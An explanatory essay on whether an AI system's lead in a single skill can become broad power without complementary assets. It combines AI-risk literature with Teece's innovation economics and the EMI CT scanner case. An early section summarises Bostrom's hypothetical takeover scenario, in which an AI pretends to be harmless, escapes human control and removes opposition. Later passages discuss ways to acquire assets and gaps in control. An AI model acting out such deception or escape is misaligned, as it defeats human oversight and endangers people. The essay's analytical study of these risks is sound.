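# Can Superiority in a Single Capability Become Broad Power Without Complementary Assets?

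## The claim that one superhuman skill could lead to broad power

An AI system has single-capability superiority when it performs far above the best humans in one domain, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research, without the same lead in others. Some writers on AI risk argue that such a system, or the people who control it, could use that lead to gain broad power, and in the extreme case control of the world. Others doubt this because power also depends on things that skill alone does not supply, such as money, machines, allies and legal standing. A parallel in innovation economics is David Teece's theory of why inventors with the best technology often lose to firms that own the factories and sales networks.

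Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for the research group AI Impacts in 2022, describes an imaginary world with many AI systems that have their own goals. ("X-risk" means existential risk.) The systems own no property, cannot vote, are not paid, and are distrusted almost everywhere. But they are very persuasive, and nobody can stop them from communicating, so there is a constant risk that people will willingly give them power. In her scenario, people's understanding of the systems' goals is the main thing that prevents this.

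Suppose a system can hack into nearly any computer in the world but has no computer, bank account or employees of its own. It can reach many assets, but they all belong to others. Whether the system is already powerful or only very skilled depends partly on how "powerful" is defined.

Capability is how well a system performs a kind of task. Power is the ability to change the world or to direct other people's conduct and resources, even against resistance. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) separates the two parts of this definition. "Power to" is what a person or group is able to do. Alice has "power over" Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. The hacking system plainly has some power to do things. The dispute is mostly about whether it can get lasting power over people who would rather it did not. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales) uses a looser definition,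 common in the literature on AI takeover, in which power is roughly anything, such as money, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives.

A complementary asset is anything besides the skill that a party needs to get results from it, such as factories, distribution, computing hardware, approvals or trust. The most extreme form of broad power is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage sufficient for complete world domination.

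### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that people dominate other animals because of a slightly expanded set of cognitive functions, which suggests that a much larger gain in intelligence would bring very great power. He then identifies six skills, which he calls superpowers, that would matter most to an AI system in taking control of the world. Grace's guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists these skills and their uses.

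| Superpower | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
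| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover |

Much of the right-hand column consists of complementary assets. Bostrom supposes that a sufficiently skilled system could get hardware, money, weapons or supporters, not that it could do without them.

A system with one superhuman skill could gain others by learning. A system with strong skills in AI research might build the social skills it lacks, and Bostrom writes that all other intellectual abilities are within the "indirect reach" of a system able to learn. Starting with a different skill would take more steps. A system that excels at trading or theft could use the money to hire AI researchers, and a persuasive one might talk them into helping.

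The takeover scenario in the chapter has four stages. Researchers first build a "seed AI", which becomes steadily better at helping to improve itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps develops every superpower it did not already have. Next, it prepares covertly by forming a robust long-term plan, pretending to be harmless, and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps by killing people at the outset to remove opposition. The system already has many skills by the time it needs factories or weapons, so the scenario depends first on turning one skill into many, and only later on using those skills to gain assets.

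Bostrom also counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, as Grace's guide explains. A system that hacks better than the best human team, but no better than all the world's security engineers working with their own tools, is superior in a single capability but does not have a superpower. Readers will see much of the argument between Bostrom and his critics differently depending on which of these two standards they have in mind.

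Bostrom sets another low threshold for the skills an agent would need to eventually take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks human intelligence is enough, as are some skill sets that are strong in only a few narrow areas. But he assumes the agent is a "wise singleton", which is patient, alert to existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. Without opponents, even modest skill can add up over a long enough time, but the hacking system with no computer of its own has opponents from the start.

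The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the starting premise. In a review quoted in Grace's guide, he observed that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared and brought no such gain in power. Bostrom likens a supercomputer's relation to a person to a person's relation to a mouse, but Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

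### Crucial capabilities

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that an AI need not be superhuman at nearly everything, as in Bostrom's scenario, to be dangerous. Superintelligence is worrying because it is assumed to include whatever abilities a takeover requires, so a system with just those abilities would be equally worrying, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities and thinks they could emerge anywhere between near-term narrow AI and full superintelligence. He focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. He also argues that a "major" strategic advantage, rather than a decisive one, is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society.

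Sotala gives no fixed level of skill at which a capability becomes dangerous, because the level depends on the defenses against it. The skill in biological attack that would pose a major risk, for example, varies with the state of the world's biological defenses. He adds that catastrophe need not take superhuman intellect at all, since someone of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. The example supports his point that the required skill can be low, but it also partly supports his critics, because that person is dangerous due to the position they hold.

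Two other works set a similar threshold. The argument in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, requires AI systems to outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, but not at every task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise holds that more limited systems can create difficult control problems if people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a higher threshold, holding that loss of control would require a combination of advanced capabilities, such as deception and a system's ability to make and maintain copies of itself. Together, these works suggest that "one superhuman skill" usually means one outstanding ability combined with several adequate ones.

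In another version of the claim, the AI system's owner seeks power, rather than the system itself. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes company heads or government officials who demand exclusive access to the most advanced systems on grounds of security or productivity. In the extreme case, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. Such an owner starts with much of what Grace's persuasive talkers lack, including a bank account, a staff and a recognized office, and so has less to acquire through the same technical lead.

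### Grace on where human power comes from

Grace rejects Bostrom's starting account of human success, arguing that people are powerful largely because they share small discoveries and accumulate them over time. She compares Alice, a genius in the stone age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Fetching one pot of water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can easily get furniture, electronics, information and drinks made on other continents. Much of Bob's power comes from the intelligence of Alice and all the people who lived between her time and his. Bob also benefits from better coordination through banks, instant messaging and the internet, whereas the most coordination in Alice's world might be an occasional trade meeting of several tribes.

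High intelligence does not seem to give individuals much power within a single society either. Grace cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and notes that Mensa, the high-IQ society, is not a major force in the world. To the objection that humans are too alike for these comparisons to reveal much, she replies that the gap between a mediocre human and the best one can be large. In chess, machines reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Still, this evidence concerns general intelligence within the human range, so it bears only indirectly on a machine that is far outside that range in one domain.

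Her second example is more directly about research skill. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, a scientist of legendary ability, joined it. If a new weapon takes a project on that scale, Grace argues, nobody should expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to make a better weapon alone, and that expectation is off by a factor of about a hundred thousand. She adds that a person twice as smart as everybody else can buy a somewhat larger share of the technology on sale to anyone, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

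Grace allows exceptions. Some achievements depend on the few most capable people in a field, or fall in a field where few people work at all. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but nobody can solve a ten, the first machine to solve a ten surpasses all of society while only mildly surpassing the best human. The total amount of AI capability also matters. Grace writes that AI systems that together amount to slightly more than one von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably can. Her Manhattan Project example is therefore a strong argument that a single somewhat superhuman system would not gain broad power, but a weak argument that a very large number of copies would not, and it hardly applies to a superpower in Bostrom's sense.

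Grace's larger concession is that if shared knowledge and good coordination made people powerful, AI systems may be well placed to become powerful in the same way. Her best guess is that they easily do better than humans at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating with one another. On this account, they might be stronger competitors than the usual story about individual intelligence implies.

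The remaining part of the objection is that AI systems may lack access to knowledge and powers that humans have. Some knowledge is embodied in habits, customs and objects. A factory's owner, for example, can use the intellectual work of the people who built it, even if neither the owner nor the internet has an explicit record of that work. People's power in society also varies greatly depending on whether they have a job, an audience, a wage, citizenship or the presidency, and humans may choose to grant AI systems few of these. If AI systems work without wages, which Grace thinks is quite plausible, their owners receive the proceeds and the systems accumulate no wealth to start from.

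In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that power in the real world comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. Physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although a Britain with many people like him built a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary capitalist ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone. One of his readers replied that this should reassure nobody, because a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself, transfer memories and share its trained parameters. The reply is a good one about numbers and coordination, but copies do not bring legitimacy with them, and a million instances of a system that nobody trusts would still need people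 willing to make agreements with them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built a framework around the gap between increases in AI capability and their effects on society. They published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025 and restated its core later that year in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In the guide, they write that a long causal chain connects capability to those effects, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They think analysis should focus on power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment.

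In a slide presentation on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a chain of four stages: a method, a product that uses it, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organizations and laws. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A model that usually gets an answer right may still be too unreliable to sell. Users take time to learn, and firms have to reorganize. One of his examples is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Later projections showed the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan notes that this projected growth does not seem to depend on any identified capability at which radiologists beat AI.

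A figure in the 2025 essay shows where the two camps disagree. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology* (2025), people who worry about superintelligence treat a more capable model as roughly the same as a more powerful one, so they concentrate on how to avoid losing control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume that capability leads to power. They think this depends on institutions, incentives and regulation, which determine who uses AI systems and under what constraints.

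Narayanan and Kapoor answer Bostrom by arguing that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A defender of Bostrom could respond that the system could overcome outside limits through hacking and social manipulation. That response depends largely on whether AI can become overwhelmingly better than people at these skills. Narayanan and Kapoor think that few real-world cognitive tasks resemble chess, where fast computation lets machines far surpass humans. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The prediction about persuasion does not cover requests that seem to serve the other party's interest, and a system that needs money or computing time can often make such requests.

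People might also remove the limits. In the forecast *AI 2027*, as described in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the United States and China recognize the value of superintelligence and set up special economic zones free of some of the usual roadblocks. The essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that adoption is slow where safety is critical, but still expects that AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as much as a prediction. They say the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the system. That is a reason to maintain the limits, but it isn't evidence that people will.

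### Four conditions

Both sides agree that capability sometimes turns into power, but they disagree about how often this happens and what else has to happen first. The claim is easier to test when divided into four conditions: the lead lasts, someone can obtain the missing assets, no other input limits the result, and the holders of assets do not respond in time.

A party that needs a year to turn a lead in one skill into broader power gains little from a lead that lasts a month. Grace points out that "human level" changes over time, because the fair comparison is with people who have the latest tools. An AI agent that makes art would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who had AI art programs too. In contests, the level needed to win also rises as opponents adapt. People get better at resisting advertisements as the advertisements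 improve, and brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defense lawyers. The useful measure is how long rivals or defenses take to match the first system to reach a given level.

Obtaining the missing assets can mean buying, borrowing, stealing or building them, persuading someone to hand them over, or accepting them as a gift. Sotala considers cases in which an AI's creators put it in charge of a major corporation, or in which it officially only gives advice, but the advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. Evidence here would be actual cases in which a system or its owner used the skill to gain control of hardware, money or people, and then kept that control.

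Even a party that holds every asset may have to wait for progress in fields where thinking is not the main bottleneck. Narayanan lists limits of knowledge, as in medical research, as well as limits of computation, which machines overcame in chess. Grace imagines a brief golden age of science in which progress is very fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and she does not count medicine among them. The test is how much the final output, such as cures, weapons or sales, rises when one input to it becomes superhuman and cheap.

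The people who hold the assets now could also make an AI's skill worthless by removing the means of using it. In the online reading group for which Grace wrote her guide to Bostrom, one participant imagined an AI that could only trade shares, but did it so well that it gathered trillions of dollars and a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would sooner shut the stock markets for good than tolerate such dominance by a single actor, and that anyone who wanted shares afterwards would have to turn up in person and sign on paper.

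*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this race as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) represents the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) represents the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Both quantities are schematic, and a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Still, the formula shows that a response already under way can come too late.

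All four conditions have to hold for any one route to succeed, which favors the skeptics. If, for illustration, each has a 70 percent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the route works about 24 percent of the time. But there may be several routes, and Sotala calls the risks disjunctive because any one of them is enough. With three independent routes at 24 percent each, the chance that at least one works is about 56 percent. Real routes are not independent, though. A bank that tightens its checks after a theft by hacking may also stop a fraud by persuasion, and a single public scare could close several routes together.

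## Why inventors can lose to the owners of factories, sales networks and approvals

Many companies have invented a successful product and earned little from it, while companies that copied it did well. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece explains this with three factors: how easily others can copy an invention, whether the industry has settled on one design, and who owns the other things needed to make and sell the product. The chapter revises the 1986 paper in which he first set out the theory.

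His subject is value capture, the share of an innovation's value that a party keeps. A large profit is not the same as power, but a party with one outstanding skill usually gets the hardware, staff and allies it lacks by paying for them. How much it can pay depends on its share of the value its skill creates.

### How easily others can copy

Teece uses the term "appropriability regime" for how well the nature of a technology and the law protect it from imitation. He calls the regime "tight" if the technology is relatively easy to protect and "loose" if protecting it is almost impossible. His example of a tight regime is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, since the company can sell the drink without revealing the recipe. His example of a loose one is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for making the best use of limited resources, which anyone who has read a description can use.

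Teece considers strong protection against imitation the exception. He writes that patents work fairly well for new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions, but rivals can "invent around" many others at modest cost, and proving infringement is often hard. Secrecy helps only if a firm can sell its product without revealing the technology behind it. Unwritten know-how is harder to copy because someone who has it usually needs to demonstrate it.

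### The emergence of a dominant design

In a young industry, firms compete by offering very different designs. They make small quantities with general-purpose equipment, so large factories and sales networks matter little. Eventually one design, or a narrow class of designs, wins most of the market. Teece's examples of such dominant designs are the Model T Ford, IBM's System/360 computer and the Douglas DC-3 airliner. Competition then shifts to price, and firms invest in specialized equipment to produce at scale.

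An inventor can lose at this point even if it has the factories it needs. A follower may copy the idea, change it, and see the changed version become the standard. Steam-powered cars were at first more reliable than their rivals, but none of their early makers survived once the petrol car with a closed body became dominant.

The de Havilland Comet, a British jet airliner that entered service before Boeing's 707, illustrates the danger of committing early to a flawed design more than the importance of complementary assets. It often appears in lists of innovators who lost to imitators, but Teece notes that its design had both technical and commercial flaws. De Havilland had already put the plane into production, and the sunk costs and damage to its reputation kept the company from switching to a design like Boeing's. Douglas, not de Havilland, took second place behind Boeing.

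Inventors are more likely to end up with the dominant design if they can build prototypes cheaply and stay close to their users. Aircraft makers can afford to try only a few variations, so they are less likely to succeed at this than firms that can test many.

### Generic, specialized and cospecialized assets

Nearly every innovation needs complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support. Teece sorts these assets by how much they and the innovation depend on each other.

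A generic asset needs no tailoring to the innovation. For example, a factory can make a new running shoe with general equipment, apart from the molds for the soles. With a specialized asset, dependence runs mainly one way. Container shipping depended heavily on trucks, but truckers depended less on container shipping because they could cheaply switch from containers to flatbeds. Cospecialized assets and innovations depend on each other. Mazda's rotary-engine cars needed repair shops that could service the engine, and those shops needed Mazda to keep selling it.

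If copying is easy, the type of asset largely determines who profits. Firms can get generic assets from many suppliers, so owning them gives little advantage. Specialized assets take time and money to build, and are worth little if the product fails. Heart pacemaker technology, for example, was easy to imitate, so success soon depended on access to specialized marketing. Teece thinks established firms could conceivably take all of the profit in the rare case where they completely monopolize the specialized assets and the inventor has no protection.

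Royal Crown, a small beverage company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi-Cola followed almost immediately, and Royal Crown gained no significant advantage from either idea. Royal Crown couldn't keep canned cola secret, as Coca-Cola did with its syrup formula, because anyone could see the cans on sale.

### A bargaining example

Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, restates Teece's theory in terms of bargaining. Several parties hold assets that create value when combined, and what each can demand depends partly on what it could earn without the others. An effective patent lets the inventor block the whole deal. Without such a patent, the other parties may be able to go ahead with an imitator.

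Suppose an inventor and a factory owner can together make a product worth 100. In a simple bargaining model, each side gets its outside option, which is what it could earn without the deal, plus half of what remains. If the inventor's outside option is *a* and the owner's is *b*, then:

inventor's share = *a* + (100 − *a* − *b*) / 2

If neither side has an alternative, each gets 50. If an imitator appears and the owner could earn 80 by working with it, the deal with the inventor adds only 20. They split that 20 equally, so the owner gets 90 and the inventor gets 10. The invention is as good as before, but the inventor can now charge only for its lead over the imitator.

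But the inventor gets nearly all of the 100 if nobody can imitate the product and many interchangeable factory owners compete for the work. An owner who demands 50 will lose the job to one who asks for 40, who will lose it to one who asks for less. If there is still no imitator but only one existing owner, who has no alternative, an inventor who could build a factory alone and clear 40 gets that 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70.

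The equal split is an assumption, and a side that urgently needs cash may have to accept less. Winter says exact amounts are hard to predict in such cases, and that a veto does not entitle its holder to the whole surplus. He also points out that an invention is worth making whenever the inventor's share of its value exceeds its cost, even if that share is small. Ten percent of a product worth $10 billion is $1 billion, enough to buy many generic assets.

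### Whether to license, partner or build

An inventor can license the technology, partner with a company that owns the assets it lacks, or build or buy those assets itself. Licensing works best when the technology is well protected from copying and many suppliers can provide what the inventor lacks. Universal Oil Products, a research firm that developed oil refining processes, could succeed by licensing without becoming an oil company.

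Petrochemical inventors can also hold power over factory owners by controlling the supply of a catalyst, a substance that drives the reaction. Many of their processes depend on one, and rivals cannot work out how to make it by analyzing its structure. A company that licenses the process therefore needs the inventor to keep supplying the catalyst. If the company breaks the contract, the inventor can stop the supply and perhaps force the plant to close.

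*Appropriating the Returns from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2008) summarizes who tends to profit in each situation, using "specialized" to include cospecialized assets.

| Protection | Generic assets | Specialized assets |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | Consumers get most of the value, as with simple toys | Asset owners get most of the value, as with EMI's medical scanner |
| Tight | The inventor gets most of the value, as with chip designers that outsource manufacturing | Inventor and asset owners share the value, as in biotechnology, unless one firm has both |

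An inventor with tight protection still needs specialized assets, but has time to acquire them before imitators can compete for them. Contracting for these assets is risky because one side must make an investment that becomes worthless if the relationship breaks down. Suppose the factory owner in the example must first spend 60 on tooling that has no other use. The product is worth 100, so the project would produce a net gain of 40. But once the owner has bought the tooling, the inventor can reopen the terms. The two then bargain over the full 100, and the owner receives 50, for an overall loss of 10. An owner who foresees this will refuse the deal, and both sides will miss a profitable opportunity.

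The inventor also risks imitation, because it may have to explain how the invention works to win a partner. If the owner's outside option rises from 0 to 80 as a result, the inventor's share falls from 50 to 10. Teece adds that inventors have reason to exaggerate the value of an innovation, which makes partners wary. Canon agreed to supply parts from its copiers for Apple's LaserWriter printer only after Apple had contracted to pay for a certain number of them, so Apple took on much of the financial risk.

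Owning the assets avoids many of these problems but takes money and time. Teece advises inventors with weak protection against imitation to rank the assets by importance and own the critical ones, or to take a minority stake if they are short of cash. He sees no point in building a specialized asset that imitators can build faster and more cheaply. An inventor in that position can lose even with the best available strategy.

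Permission to sell can also be a bottleneck. Teece thinks private owners can rarely gain complete control of an asset without a government's cooperation. But a government can close its market to a foreign inventor, who must then license the technology to local firms, and can stop those firms from bidding against one another. In the example, the inventor would again face what is in effect a single factory owner, instead of many competing ones.

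### EMI and the CT scanner

EMI, a British company best known for its music business, also did research in electronics. One of its engineers, Godfrey Hounsfield, had the idea for the computed tomography (CT) scanner in 1967. The scanner passes X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into an image of a single slice, whereas an ordinary X-ray image superimposes organs and bones. *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1991) reports that Hounsfield's first research prototype took nine days to collect the data for one image. The model that EMI put on the market in 1972 took five minutes. Teece calls the technology the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays.

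EMI entered the United States in 1973, where the Mayo Clinic and Massachusetts General Hospital received the first machines. The American market grew about fiftyfold in four years. Mitchell gives these figures for US sales and market shares:

| | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT sales, $ million | 7 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 360 |
| EMI, % | 100 | 98 | 71 | 37 | 41 |
| Technicare, % | 0 | 0 | 11 | 46 | 20 |
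| General Electric, % | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| All others, % | 0 | 2 | 17 | 14 | 22 |

EMI lost the lead to Technicare, a maker of nuclear imaging equipment, in 1976, regained it in 1977 and lost it again in 1978. General Electric (GE) soon overtook Technicare. In 1979, Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a merger with Thorn Electrical Industries. GE later bought EMI's former scanner business from Thorn. By Teece's count, EMI had lost market leadership within six years of its American launch and had left the business by the eighth. It still received royalties, but most of the profit went to others.

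Teece's explanation is that the scanner was far more sophisticated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed a lot of training and servicing. EMI could not provide these, could not easily contract for them, and was slow to see how important they were. At the end of 1974 it had five people selling and servicing scanners in the United States. Orders soon exceeded what its British plants could make, creating a backlog of more than a year, and its Chicago plant did not open until late 1976. GE had sold X-ray equipment since the 1890s and had the largest direct sales network for radiology in the country.

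EMI's patent protection was also weak. Mitchell writes that most competitors ignored the patents, hoping that courts would reject them or that EMI would settle. GE was one of the first buyers of an EMI scanner, and according to Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel it took the machine apart to learn how to build its own. The courts later upheld some of EMI's claims, but too late to save the business. In 1983 an American judge was still dealing with a suit over its scanner patents (Weinfeld, *EMI Ltd. v. Picker Intern., Inc.*, 1983).

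The fate of other entrants partly supports Teece. American Science & Engineering, an industrial X-ray company, introduced a newer type of scanner in 1976 that promised much better images, but won only about 1 percent of the market. Syntex and Varian, which licensed designs from Stanford University, had few ties to radiologists and soon gave up. But a sales network was of little use until a company had a competitive scanner to sell. Picker, Philips and Siemens had excellent ties to radiologists, but each had only about 1 percent of the market in 1977 because they had arrived late.

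### Other explanations for EMI's failure

EMI's technical lead did not last. CT technology went through four generations in five years, and competitors introduced every generation after the first. Moore's *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond* describes how EMI's British managers preferred their slower design because its images were better, while American hospitals wanted faster scans. The managers also refused to tell EMI's own engineers near Chicago how the image software worked, until one of the Americans reverse-engineered it.

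The Chicago team then designed a new scanner, the 7070, which was faster and sharper than GE's. A rival project in Britain and a redesign to include more British parts delayed it by nine months. EMI still took more than 80 orders within a year. After the merger, Thorn tried to cancel them and offered to pay the hospitals' costs, but most hospitals with firm orders insisted on delivery. Moore's account favors the American engineers, and it was supplied by Bio-Imaging Research, a company some of them later founded. But even in this account, EMI regained the technical lead and could not match GE's discounts, marketing and established position in hospitals.

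Managers also misjudged demand. In Britain, a few regional hospitals shared expensive equipment, and Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel argue that EMI expected something similar in the United States, where hospitals compete by buying the latest devices. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* (2004) blames weak oversight. EMI's directors seem never to have approved the decision to build a full manufacturing operation in America, and for a time the medical division had no full-time head. EMI was also short of money, because its music business had suffered setbacks and it was expanding into several other kinds of medical imaging.

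Regulation also shrank the market. In the late 1970s, "certificate of need" rules required American hospitals to get official approval before buying expensive equipment, and some manufacturers responded by selling scanners in modules priced at $149,000, just below a common threshold of $150,000. The rules affected every manufacturer, so they do not explain why GE did better than EMI, although a rich company could wait out a slump more easily.

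These causes are hard to separate. EMI was building the assets it lacked, and its recovery in 1977 suggests it had made real progress. If Mitchell's market shares also hold for revenue, EMI's American sales rose from about $57 million in 1975 to $148 million in 1977. The case is good evidence that an inventor needs to acquire complementary assets quickly and have enough money to keep them, but weaker evidence that an inventor who starts without them is bound to fail.

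Teece thinks EMI should have formed a partnership with a company like Siemens, while Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel suggest licensing the scanner to GE. Based on the bargaining example, either deal would probably have been worth most in the early 1970s, before anyone else could build a scanner. A deal would also have carried risks. EMI did license manufacturing to Toshiba, its distributor in Japan, and by early 1978 Toshiba was developing its own scanner from the licensed design.

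TiVo's later case looks similar. The company launched a digital video recorder in 1999 and licensed its design to the satellite company DIRECTV, among others. *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2016) describes how such partners turned to generic suppliers, while cable and satellite companies used their existing customers to take most of the profit. Other pioneers, including Intel in microprocessors and Genentech in biotechnology, kept their lead for decades. Estimating how often inventors lose requires statistical studies, because famous cases can only illustrate how it happens.

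### Teece's revision for digital technologies

The original theory covered a single product and mostly ignored changes over time. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, keeps the theory's main factors but extends it to groups of firms whose products depend on one another. Profit still tends to go to whoever owns the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits the whole result, but the bottleneck can move. For example, when mobile networks become faster, video companies may earn more while network operators pay for the new equipment.

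Many digital firms now compete through platforms, which are products that other firms build on. In the early 2000s, five companies made 70 to 80 percent of the world's mobile phones and seemed unbeatable because of their technology and marketing. Apple entered with the iPhone, its existing iTunes Store and a strong brand, and within a year it added an App Store where outside developers could sell software. By the end of 2008, the iPhone dominated the market for expensive phones. The older companies still had their factories and sales channels, but these had become less important than software.

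Teece also considers enabling technologies, which can improve over time and lead to further inventions in many applications. He includes artificial intelligence among them, though how much value AI companies keep is a separate question. Teece argues that the wider the range of uses, the smaller the share of the value the inventor is likely to keep, because no single firm can own the complementary assets for all of them. Customers know this, so the inventor cannot credibly threaten to do everything itself.

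In 1959 Pilkington, a British family firm, introduced a new way of making flat glass. By 1974 the process cost about 75 percent less than the older method for plate glass. In the simple version of the theory, Pilkington's strong patents should have brought it most of the value. But it could not build plants worldwide, so it licensed the process for 6 percent of revenues, and most of the benefit went to other manufacturers and to consumers.

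Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues (2021), in *Profiting from enabling technologies?*, identify further difficulties for inventors of technologies with many uses. Inventors often cannot foresee every use, so their patents may not cover all of them, and it is hard to watch for infringement in many industries at once. A general technology may also suit each use less well than one designed for it. The paper's example is Echelon, a start-up that in 1990 launched a network for automation systems in buildings, factories, homes and transport. Tens of millions of devices used its standards, but the company lacked the assets it needed in so many industries, and it was sold for $45 million in 2018.

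### Reshaping an industry

A common criticism of the 1986 theory is that it treats an industry's structure as fixed. Jacobides, Knudsen and Augier (2006), in *Benefiting from innovation*, drew attention to "industry architectures", the ways an industry divides up work and profits. Later research has treated these as fluid, and Teece came to share much of this view. Pisano and Teece (2007), in *How to Capture Value from Innovation*, begin with familiar stories of inventors who lost, such as the maker of Hydrox, a cookie that came before the Oreo. They then argue that managers often wrongly assume that the legal environment and the structure of their industry are beyond their control.

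Pisano and Teece think even small firms can change both, for instance by putting information into the public domain, helping to set standards, or promoting modular designs whose parts different firms can make. In the bargaining example, an inventor facing a single factory owner could publish the specifications for the factory's part of the work. If enough other firms learn to do that work, they will compete for it, and the inventor may keep most of the 100 as long as nobody can copy the invention itself. A firm may also weaken its own protection, as Tesla did in 2014 when it opened its electric-car patents to others, possibly to make its technology a standard, while still investing in batteries and its brand.

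Opening a product to other companies can backfire. IBM's personal computer of 1981 was technically ordinary, but IBM had a trusted name and published technical information that let others make software and equipment for it. By mid-1983 there were at least 3,000 such products, which IBM had not needed to build or contract for. This openness also helped rivals make compatible computers, and within a few years IBM no longer dominated the market. Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, owned no computer factories. But as Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel point out, it had given IBM only a nonexclusive license, so it could sell the same system to IBM's competitors. It kept its lead in operating systems for more than 25 years.

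## What studies of industries show about when inventors win

Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel list EMI among eight innovators that lost to imitators, along with Ampex in video recorders and Bowmar in pocket calculators. They chose each company because it lost. Other researchers have studied samples that also include winners.

### How often market pioneers fail

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories over time. Earlier studies had found that the first company in a market usually kept a large advantage, but those studies left out companies that had not survived and relied on companies' own reports of who came first. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of market pioneers failed, and that pioneers held only about 10 percent of their markets on average. The companies that became early market leaders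 entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and only about 8 percent of them failed.

Being first therefore seems to be worth less than people had assumed, although a failure rate of one half does not show that inventors usually lose. A pioneer in this study is the first company to sell a product in a new category, which may not be the company that invented the product or made the best version. The failure rates also don't show why pioneers fail. A company that enters 13 years late and wins may have a better product, more money, or both.

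### How companies protect their inventions

Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked American manufacturers what protected their inventions from competitors. Managers of 1,478 research labs answered in 1994, about 54 percent of those eligible. For each method of protection, they estimated the share of their recent innovations for which it had been effective. The averages were:

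| Method | New products, % | New production processes, % |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time (being ahead of rivals) | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| Secrecy | 51.0 | 50.6 |
| Complementary manufacturing | 45.6 | 43.0 |
| Complementary sales and service | 42.7 | 30.7 |
| Patents | 34.8 | 23.3 |

The columns add up to more than 100 because companies often used several methods for the same innovation. Cohen and colleagues also found that industries that relied heavily on lead time tended to rely on manufacturing and sales too. The link was so close that the researchers treat all of these as one strategy. Perhaps a head start is worth most to a company that can quickly make and sell the product, or perhaps good factories and sales networks create the head start. The survey results don't establish which explanation is right, but under either one a technical lead is worth more to a company that already has those assets.

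Patents mattered more in some industries than in others. They protected about 50 percent of new drugs and 55 percent of new medical equipment, the highest figure for any industry. EMI's scanner was medical equipment, but the survey took place two decades after its launch, and a 1982 court reform had strengthened American patents since then. The most common reason managers gave for not patenting a recent invention was that rivals could legally invent around the patent. Many also worried about how much a patent application would reveal.

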